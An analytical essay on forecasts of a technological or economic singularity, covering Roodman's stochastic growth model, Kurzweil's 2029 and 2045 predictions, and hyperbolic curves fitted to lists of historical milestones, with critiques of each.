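In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether this reflects continuous acceleration or a new mode of growth. Forecasters who assume continuous acceleration can estimate a blow-up date from all the data, whereas Hanson, who assumed distinct economic modes, had two past transitions from which to guess the timing of a third.

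### A hyperbola with random shocks

Anyone who fits a smooth curve to history treats departures from it as errors that leave the future unaffected. But a plague or an early invention changes the point from which all later growth starts. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore built the shocks into the growth process:

dY = (sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW.

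Here Y is world output. The first term represents output reinvested in the sources of growth, such as people, machines and ideas. The second, with a negative δ, represents the decay of those sources. In the third term, dW is a random push at each instant, and σ sets its strength. Roodman chose the square root largely because it makes the equation solvable.

The constant B sets how strongly growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Any value above zero makes a blow-up possible. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

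Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In some the economy took off before 3000 BCE, and in others it still had not by 5000 CE. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, half of the paths reached infinity by 2047, and the 95 percent margin on that median date was 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching infinity was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped the shocks would make infinity possible but not inevitable. That figure holds only if the equation is exactly right and remains so, which is far less certain than odds of 10⁶⁹ to 1.

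The date also varied with the data.

| Data | Median blow-up date |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Adding nineteen years of data moved the date sixteen years later, as the first and fourth rows show. Someone who had repeated the calculation throughout this period would have seen the forecast date of infinite output move later almost as fast as time passed.

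The reason is that growth had slowed. On Maddison's figures, world output grew by nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 3 percent for the rest of the century. Roodman's equation contains the size of the economy but not its recent growth rate, so it treats each slow decade as a run of unlucky shocks that has no bearing on the next. If one ignores shocks and decay, the growth rate at time t is

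1/[B(t* − t)],

which for a blow-up in 2047 comes to 6.5 percent in 2019, about twice the actual rate.

To measure the mismatch, Roodman fitted the model for each date only to earlier data, simulated what might come next and ranked actual output among the results. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 were all low. If the shocks were independent, as the equation assumes, high and low ranks should be mixed. The long runs of each suggest lasting changes, first with the Industrial Revolution and again in the later twentieth century.

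He still thought the slowdown might be only a pause. Earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, and he argued that economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady. Standard models assume a constant rate of technological improvement rather than deriving it. If richer societies invest more in people, machines and research, the same models tend to explode or collapse, and this can happen even if ideas are getting harder to find. American income per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, although population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 percent. This is a puzzle, but it isn't evidence that acceleration will resume. Falling birth rates also explain part of the change since 1960.

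Roodman did not expect output to become infinite, because new technology takes time to spread and an economy that advances in finite steps can become enormous but never infinite. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, make the same point about models in which innovations come from combining existing things. They fitted world output from 700 to 2018 with a curve close to Roodman's, proportional to 1/(t* − t)², and showed that the infinity appears only if time is treated as continuous.

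In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that sunlight slowly renews and production uses up. Output soared until the resources ran out, then fell to zero. He took the blow-up as a sign that human development is unstable and could lead either to another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, or to collapse.

### How much depends on the oldest figures

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, objected that the case for one long hyperbola relies on early population estimates that are little more than guesses. Without them, most of the acceleration could come from the Industrial Revolution, and nobody can infer a general law from a single event.

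Roodman tested how errors in the old data would affect his forecast. He gave ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, then lowered every figure in proportion to its uncertainty, which cut the oldest by almost two-thirds. This moved the median date from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way gave a median of 2043. Johansen and Sornette's date also changed little when they left out their earliest data points.

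These tests confirm that the date depends mainly on recent data, but they don't settle Garfinkel's broader question of whether growth followed the curve in ancient times. Moving all the old figures in the same direction leaves their pattern largely intact, but the real errors may differ from one century to the next. Yakovenko's finding that population growth was close to hyperbolic only after 1700 supports Garfinkel. Separate histories of Eurasia, Africa and the Americas could have provided independent tests, but Roodman judged the regional data too sparse or uncertain.

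In the discussion of Garfinkel's article, Roodman granted that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may offer little more insight than a verbal argument. He still defended modelling the shocks explicitly, pointing out that any curve, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if its misses are simply called errors.

### Signs of acceleration in recent data

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy should look like if a singularity were approaching, which let him avoid the ancient figures. In his model, growth keeps accelerating if information and computing can replace other goods and inputs easily enough. If consumers were substituting that easily, they would spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose production was improving fastest. Nordhaus found that on balance they did not, because falling prices outweighed the extra purchases.

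On the producers' side, Nordhaus looked for faster productivity growth and for capital growing ever faster relative to output, and found neither. He did find two other signs of a singularity. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of computers, software and similar assets in total capital. But both trends were too slow to bring a singularity before about 2100, and he concluded that it was not near. Kendiukhov notes that Nordhaus used "singularity" for any large acceleration of growth and did not distinguish this from a true blow-up.

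The tests detect a gradual acceleration well but a sudden one less well. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the growth rate is less than half a percent above its previous level in 2040 and 6 percent above it in 2041 (for example, 3.18 percent a year instead of 3). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Nordhaus's trends would have given almost no warning of this, though the same could be said of any hypothetical sudden change.

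Output and productivity in 2025 and 2026 show no such break. The International Monetary Fund put world growth in 2025 at a little over 3 percent and expected about the same for 2026. American output per hour has grown about 2 percent a year or slightly more, which is faster than in the 2010s but close to its average since the Second World War.

Roodman's equation without shocks or decay requires growth of about 8.6 percent in 2026 to blow up in 2047. Output would have reached $124 trillion that year, in 1990 dollars, whereas growth of 3 percent a year since 2019 gives about $90 trillion. Restarting the equation from the lower figure moves the blow-up to 2051, so the time remaining falls by only three years between 2019 and 2026.

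## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. This quantity is narrower than world output and has grown much faster and more steadily. He expects computers to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to come around 2045.

Kurzweil invented speech-recognition software and reading machines for blind people before he became known for his forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) explains that he began to study trends in the 1970s because an invention has to suit the technology and markets of the year it comes out.

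In the same book, he defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that human life is irreversibly transformed. He expects people to have merged with their machines by then, partly through nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel to the brain and interact with its neurons. He considers life after the Singularity difficult to foresee, whereas Vinge thought it impossible. Kurzweil also expects growth rates to remain finite, though so high that progress will seem infinitely fast to anyone without an enhanced brain.

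### The dates since 1999

According to the publisher's description of Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Book Excerptise reproduces, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020, with human-level abilities "not far behind". Kurzweil says he has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI since 1999. In an early essay, reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), he placed the Singularity shortly before the middle of the century without naming a year, but by 2005 he had settled on 2045.

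Kurzweil has kept both dates. In his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he repeats 2045 and calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. He told Science Friday that human-level AI would probably come before 2029 but that he saw no reason to change the forecast. In a more recent podcast interview, which TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarizes, he said people would not be convinced in 2026, but might be in 2027 or 2028.

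His predictions for those dates have varied more. For 2029 he has usually said that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes him saying that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". That is a much harder standard, because plumbers and surgeons do much that a typed conversation can't test.

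### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that progress accelerates through feedback, because people use each generation of technology to create the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, for example, so every improvement makes the next one easier. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil regards biological evolution as an earlier part of the same process, in which DNA led to brains and brains led to technology.

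Any single method improves along an S-curve, levelling off as it reaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that people then switch to a method with higher limits, so the S-curves join up and progress as a whole remains exponential.

His main example is computing, which has used in turn electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of the five. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

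Suppose each method makes computing a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and then stalls, and a successor is always ready. Three methods in a row make computing a billion times cheaper in sixty years, and the series looks roughly straight on a logarithmic axis. But if the third method arrives ten years late, the same improvement takes seventy years. Past successors arrived soon enough to keep computing on its curve, but nothing in the theory ensures that the next one will.

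Kurzweil put the feedback into equations in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

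He then adds N, the money spent on computing, which also grows exponentially, and assumes that

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂NW.

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it rises in proportion to spending. Knowledge therefore grows as a double exponential, which has no blow-up date. Kurzweil also considered equations with a finite-time singularity, such as dW/dt = W². He rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential.

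### Computing per dollar

The data came from 49 calculators and computers, the oldest of which the US Census had used in 1890. For each machine, Kurzweil worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He summarized the series with the formula

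log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4ˣ − 11,

where S is the number of calculations per second for $1,000 and x is the number of centuries since 1900. For the year 2000, x is 1 and the right-hand side is 9.4, so $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

The formula fits his equations badly in one respect. Its growth rate rises by only about 1.2 percent a year, while the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005. If progress sped up in proportion to spending, computing power would have accelerated far more than it did.

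In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil described the series as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" that had continued for 81 years. Such a line means a constant growth rate, without the acceleration he had found so striking in 2001. expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a reader's summary of the 2024 book, gives a doubling time of about 16 months. Kurzweil still used the graph to support his date in 2024, when he held up a printout of it to show why the Singularity was only twenty years away, according to The New York Times' *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I*.

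### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, the amount he thought necessary to reproduce what each region of the brain does. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much in 2023, although *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the year as 2020.

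Hardware alone would not make a machine intelligent, so Kurzweil also needed a date for the software. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and thought scientists would have effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. With both available, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. That date therefore depends on both a crossing point on the hardware curve and a separate judgement about neuroscience.

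The calculation for 2045 starts from the combined capacity of ten billion human brains, which at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each is 10²⁶. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructs the next steps from the book. Kurzweil expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would together perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains.

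Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects the computers built in a year to have a combined capacity of 10³⁵ calculations per second by then, a billion times that of all human brains. He does not place the Singularity earlier because he thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded enough.

AI Impacts found no reason for choosing a billion. If machines as powerful as all of humanity appear every year from the early 2030s, it is unclear why a profound transformation should wait another decade or more. A billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something drastic must surely have happened.

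Even if one accepts the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, the 2045 date is imprecise. Kurzweil's own formula reaches the threshold in 2049, and the date depends heavily on whether the doubling time keeps shrinking. The table starts from the formula's value for 2005, about 5 × 10¹⁰, and shows when computing would reach the threshold at different growth rates.

| Doubling time after 2005 | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second |
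|---|---|
| Keeps shrinking, as in the formula | 2049 |
| One year | 2056 |
| 16 months | 2073 |

The straight line that Kurzweil describes today would thus be nearly thirty years late in reaching the threshold he set in 2005. A tenfold increase in spending would shorten the delay by only about four and a half years.

### What happens if the threshold is wrong

Kurzweil's 2045 is the date at which a threshold is reached, so choosing a different threshold changes the date. By contrast, multiplying every value of N in the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t) by 1,000 does not change the blow-up date t*.

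In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil mentions that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his usual figure. That is about ten more doublings, which would move the Singularity from 2045 to 2055 if computing power doubles every year, or to 2058 if it doubles every 16 months. In the formula, where growth keeps speeding up, the delay is only about six years.

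In defence of his dates, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift them by relatively few years. That is true as long as the trend in computing power continues and intelligence depends mainly on computing power.

Kurzweil's description of 2045 has changed by about a factor of 1,000. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 our intelligence would "expand a millionfold". If ten billion people each had a million times the computing power of a brain, the total would be 10³², a thousandth of the 10³⁵ he required in 2005. An exponential curve should reach a lower threshold sooner, but he has kept the same date.

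### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones in evolution and technology rather than computer prices. It starts with the origin of life and continues through events such as the first mammals, walking upright, farming, writing and the telephone. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The gap from the origin of life to complex cells is two billion years, and the gap from the personal computer to the World Wide Web is fourteen years. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

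An obvious objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. He answered with two more charts. One combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The other was based on the physicist Theodore Modis's attempt to merge such lists into 28 milestones. All three charts showed the same acceleration.

The charts support his claim that acceleration is a general feature of evolution and began long before computers. He also says that the rate of fundamental technical change now doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century should see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. But he calculated 2029 and 2045 from the price data, not from these charts. The countdown chart's title is misleading both for this reason and because its horizontal axis counts back from the present, not from 2045.

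### Hardware, software and the limits of trends

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, criticized the forecast in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his argument that human-level AI needs software and that there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, find some way to duplicate brains, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought scientists had barely begun to understand the brain and would not finish by 2045 unless progress accelerated massively.

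Kurzweil agreed that software was essential but thought neuroscience was accelerating. AI Impacts noted that he had shown brain research was progressing quickly but had not compared its pace with that of hardware, so the software might come long after the computers.

Companies built the AI systems of 2026 by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, not by scanning brains. This approach is closest to Allen's third route. Kurzweil had mentioned the possibility in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn by reading all the world's literature, but he thought copying the brain's design was the "most compelling scenario". Allen was right to doubt that neuroscience would advance so fast, but neuroscience mattered less to AI than either man expected.

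The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, objected that no exponential trend can continue indefinitely. The chip industry's plans at the time covered only two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power. In the comments, Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil by citing a century of growth in computing power across five kinds of hardware, and the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Another commenter asked why a trend that has to end some day should be expected to last another thirty years.

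Lloyd's limit counters the claim that physics rules out 10²⁶ calculations per second, but it doesn't show that engineers can build such a machine for $1,000. More generally, the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* argues that each advance gives people better tools but leaves harder problems, so progress speeds up only if the tools improve faster than the problems get harder.

Critics also doubt that computing is typical of technology. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he picked examples that fit his law and left out many technologies that do not. John Horgan, the journalist who had interviewed McKenna, debated Kurzweil in 2008. In *The Singularity Cult* (Horgan, 2025), he recalls reminding the large audience that science had made little progress against cancer and schizophrenia.

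Kurzweil replies that his law works best for information technologies, and that everything important will eventually become one. In 2005 he expected people in the 2020s to use tabletop machines to make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information. No such machine was on sale in 2026, so slow progress in housing, transport and much of medicine still limits what faster computers can do for people.

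### Cheaper computing and economic growth

Quiggin's copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a book would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. He used the delay to show that great progress in computing had left much of life unchanged, then asked what would happen to the economy if computing kept getting cheaper.

The answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so total spending stays the same. If the elasticity is above 1, they buy more than twice as much and spending rises, and if it is below 1, spending falls.

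Suppose the price of computing halves every two years for twenty years, making it about a thousand times cheaper. With an elasticity of 1.5, total spending on computing grows about 32-fold. Digital technology takes over more of the economy, and those parts begin to improve as fast as computers do. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending falls to about one thirty-second of its original level. Computers become almost free but contribute less and less to growth, and the rest of the economy carries on as before.

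Quiggin concluded that steady growth of about 3 percent a year would continue only if the elasticity stayed very close to 1, which he called a knife-edge. He suggested that it might, because weather forecasting and many other tasks need exponentially more computing to improve steadily, so even a huge fall in price may bring only gradual gains. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but did not rule out a period of extraordinary growth.

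Quiggin reposted the review with few changes in 2012. He returned to it after a debate about AI and economic growth in October 2026, and *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) added the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The economic argument has held up better than the subtitle, since AI already surpasses nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, yet world output still grows at about 3 percent a year. Kurzweil's threshold for 2045 is a quantity of computing, and the elasticity argument explains why reaching it need not transform the economy to the same extent.

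### Kurzweil's record

Supporters often say that Kurzweil's predictions have been 86 percent accurate. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* attributes this figure to his own scoring of 147 predictions. It combines the 115 that he judged entirely correct in his 2010 review of forecasts for 2009 with 12 more that he judged "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a year or two.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong organized two independent assessments of predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the first, volunteers judged about half of the forecasts for 2009 right and half wrong, which Armstrong thought was good for ten-year predictions. For the second, published in 2020, he split the chapter on 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers rated them on a scale from true to false. More than half of the ratings were "false," the lowest category. The scores depend on how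 one divides and interprets the statements, but a group of outsiders judges vague predictions better than the person who made them.

His hardware forecasts leave less room for interpretation. He expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. He was much too early about personal computers, forecasting 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2020 or 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ standard calculations per second, and about sixteen times as many at the lowest precision used for AI. Per $1,000, that is between 12 and 200 times less than he forecast. If performance per dollar doubled every 16 months, closing the gap would take another five to ten years.

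Kurzweil's forecasts for biology have been less accurate. Computerwoche lists his prediction that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, which did not happen. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted it would take five to ten years. The weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work mainly by making people less hungry.

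### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

The forecast of human-level AI looks much stronger than these misses suggest. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 1999, few experts expected AI to do such things within thirty years.

The usual form of the Turing test is no longer very hard for machines. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a stricter version, in which each judge questions each candidate for two hours, giving a machine many more chances to make a revealing mistake.

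AI remains further from doing everything that any human can do. It still fails at much ordinary paid work, and robots are much less capable than people in unfamiliar surroundings. So whether Kurzweil proves right in 2029 may depend on which of his definitions one uses.

His supporters already consider the forecast on track. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* says that anyone who has used the latest models can see that it is. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Popular Mechanics article republished in Croatia, finds no evidence against the forecast but reports that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to a trillion operations per second. In 2001, he estimated the brain's capacity at 20,000 times that rate.

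If Kurzweil's 2029 forecast came true, it would lend only limited support to his forecast for 2045. AI has advanced this far even though $1,000 still does not buy the computing power of a human brain and nobody has reverse-engineered one. Companies instead spent billions of dollars on data centres and found better ways to train their systems. The 2045 date depends much more directly on the price of computing, which must fall by a factor of at least 100 billion from its 2025 level before $1,000 buys what Kurzweil's calculation requires.

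## Curves fitted to lists of historical milestones

Some authors have tried to calculate an end date for acceleration from lists of chosen turning points in cosmic, biological and human history. The gaps between these milestones shrink towards the present, so they fit a curve to estimate when the gaps would reach zero. The dates so far include 1981, 2004, 2027 and 2029. Ray Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart uses the same kind of data, but he never calculated a date from it.

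### The lists of Modis and Panov

The physicist Theodore Modis published a list of 28 milestones in 2002, and Kurzweil used it for one of his charts. It starts with the Big Bang and ends with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains that he drew on thirteen sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Carl Sagan, a museum timeline and a list written for him by Paul Boyer, a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. Most of the dates are averages for a cluster of events, which is why some look odd. He puts the extinction of the dinosaurs about 55 million years ago, roughly 11 million years too late, because he averaged it with events such as the appearance of the first primates.

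Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, presented a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" in 2003 without knowing of Modis's work. Of his 30 references, 18 were by Russian scientists and nine more were Russian translations of Western works.

| Event | Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion, when most animal groups appeared | 430 million years ago | 510–590 million years ago |
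| First stone tools | 2.2 million years ago | 1.6–2 million years ago |
| Agriculture | 11,000 years ago | 9,000–12,000 years ago |
| Printing in Europe | 1461 | 1450–1550 |
| Steam-powered industry | 1775 | 1830–1840 |
| Nuclear energy and DNA (Modis), information revolution (Panov) | 1950 | 1950 |
| Internet (Modis), collapse of the communist bloc (Panov) | 1995 | 1991 |

Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, proposed that the revolutions follow a law in which each phase is shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67. He also extrapolated the law backwards and estimated that chemistry took five to seven billion years to produce life. That is longer than the Earth has existed, which is consistent with his hypothesis that the process took place across the Galaxy.

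### Korotayev's refit

Kurzweil had plotted the gaps between events, but Panov, and later the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev, plotted a rate, which is one divided by the length of the gap. On Modis's list, 125 years pass between the Industrial Revolution in 1775 and modern physics in 1900, so the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, then looked for the blow-up date that gave the best fit. He left out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil had done. For Modis's other 27 milestones he found

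rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

and for Panov's list

rate = 1.886/(2027 − t).

For 1775 the first formula gives 2.054/254, or 0.0081, almost exactly the rate on the list. It is about as accurate for the origin of life, where it predicts a gap of 1.95 billion years and the list has 2 billion.

Korotayev measured the quality of the fits by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. His hyperbolic curves scored 0.9989 on Modis's list and 0.9991 on Panov's. An exponential curve fitted to Modis's list scored only 0.28, according to *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev 2025), a reprint of the analysis. That exponential doubles about every 700 million years and would put the present rate at one milestone in 140,000 years. Kurzweil had called the acceleration on his charts exponential, and Korotayev was right that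 it is much closer to a hyperbola.

Taken literally, the formula requires infinitely many milestones before 2029, which Korotayev doesn't expect. World population followed a hyperbola towards almost the same date until the early 1970s, and he thinks evolution as a whole began to slow at about that time too. He therefore interprets the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point, after which change slows in the long term.

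The milestones provide hardly any evidence of a slowdown. The last gap on Modis's list is 45 years, from 1950 to 1995, where the formula gives 38. This single seven-year difference could easily come from how the milestones were dated, and the hyperbola has no turning point. Korotayev's case for a slowdown is based on population, economic growth and studies of innovation, so it depends little on milestone lists.

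Panov had obtained a different date, 2004, from his own list by finding the point on which the milestones converge if each phase is shorter than the last by the same factor. Korotayev fitted the rates in the same list and got 2027, so the difference of 23 years came from the method alone. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had published a similar calculation in 2001 that put the singularity in 1981. He interpreted the twenty years after 1981 as a period of slowing change. Panov also later studied a slowdown in science and technology.

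The historian Akop Nazaretyan drew a more dramatic conclusion from Panov's work, writing that researchers had extended the curve and found that evolution would become infinitely fast around the middle of the twenty-first century. Korotayev pointed out that nearly all the people Nazaretyan cited had never calculated such a date, and that Panov's date was 2004.

### Why the fit is so good

An R² of 0.999 over ten billion years sounds like strong evidence for a law of history. But a simple pattern of spacing is enough to produce it. Let x be the time left until t*, and suppose that this time shrinks by a constant factor a from each milestone to the next. With a = 2, milestones might come 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before t*. They are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The gap after each one is

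x − x/a = x(a − 1)/a,

and one divided by the gap is

rate = a/((a − 1)x).

This is a hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1 for any events and any value of a. Korotayev's best-fitting exponents were 1.003 and 1.01. These impressed him more than the agreement between the dates, but they mean only that both lists are spaced fairly evenly on this scale.

He was also struck by how close the two constants are, at about 2.1 and 1.9. The time left shrinks by an average factor a of 2.1 on Modis's list and about 2.65 on Panov's, for which the formula a/(a − 1) gives 1.9 and 1.6. The fitted constants are a little higher because the spacing isn't even and the exponents are slightly above 1. Any value of a between 2 and 3 gives a constant between 1.5 and 2, so two lists can differ a good deal and still have similar constants. The constant also depends on where in a gap one places the rate. Korotayev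 places it at the start, and mentions a calculation by Alexey Fomin in which using the middle brings the constant closer to 1.

A high R² does not even require the milestones to be evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale. The gap after a milestone must be shorter than x, the time left before t*, so the rate is always more than 1/x. On Modis's list it is never more than three times 1/x, while x falls from ten billion years to 79. Points that stray so little look like a line on any plot that covers eight powers of ten. Even 27 dates scattered at random along the logarithmic scale typically give an R² of about 0.97.

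R² is also nearly useless for choosing the date. Refitting Modis's list with t* anywhere between 2010 and 2060 keeps R² above 0.998, because moving t* by a few decades changes only the last few points. The date of 2029 therefore depends on a handful of recent gaps, which imply different dates. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the gap that starts in 1775 implies a blow-up in 2032, the one that starts in 1900 implies 2003, and the one that starts in 1950 implies 2042.

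Modis's milestones are more evenly spaced than chance would produce, and his method helps explain why. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) describes the method in detail for a newer list. He sorts events into periods that lengthen by a constant factor going back in time, so that they are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, then turns each cluster of events into a single milestone. Events close together on that scale therefore merge, and very short gaps disappear. Panov had no such procedure, as far as his list shows, but someone who picks twenty revolutions by hand may avoid choosing two that seem too close together.

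Two milestones are swapped between the lists, but this does not affect the fitted curve, which uses only the dates. Modis's 2022 paper dates agriculture to 19,200 years before 2000 and techniques for starting fire to 11,000. Korotayev has them the other way round and blames a misprint in one of Modis's earlier articles.

### Selection and fading memory

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber asked whether the regular spacing of milestones in his own list reflects history or the way people remember it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he observed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink to zero within the next few decades. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, put the convergence at about 2040 and placed events at powers of two before it, measured in lifetimes. If a lifetime is 80 years, writing comes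 2⁶ (64) lifetimes before 2040, at about 3080 BCE, and printing in China comes 2⁴ (16) lifetimes before, at about 760 CE.

Schmidhuber allowed each date an error of about 10 percent, which makes matches easy to find. The permitted ranges cover 29 percent of the logarithmic scale. If there are five notable events to choose from between each power of two and the next, the chance that at least one falls within range is 82 percent.

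He then suggested that people's memories and history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, such as the last ten years, the ninety before those and the nine hundred before those. Important events would then always seem to speed up towards the present, which might be why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he reposted twenty years later because he still believed it. He thought that if someone like Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would also have shown a singularity just ahead. Kelly used a version of the chart by the journalist Kevin Drum (2005), who extended Kurzweil's line because it stopped about thirty years before the present. The extended line implied that major inventions were now arriving about a week apart.

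In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called this extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis that counts back from the present never reaches today, let alone the future. He said the chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated.

Korotayev avoids the problem by measuring time back from a fitted date instead of from the present. If history followed his hyperbola, Franklin would not have found a singularity in 1800. Extrapolating from the last complete gap on Modis's list by then, from 1461 to 1775, gives 2106. Kelly's argument works only if Franklin would have chosen different events, with more from his own century, and settling that would require lists made in earlier periods. Korotayev mentions one early calculation, made in 1909 by the American historian Henry Adams, who worked from human history and got 1921 in one version and 2025 in another.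 The earlier date was only twelve years away when Adams wrote, as Kelly would expect, but the later one was more than a century away.

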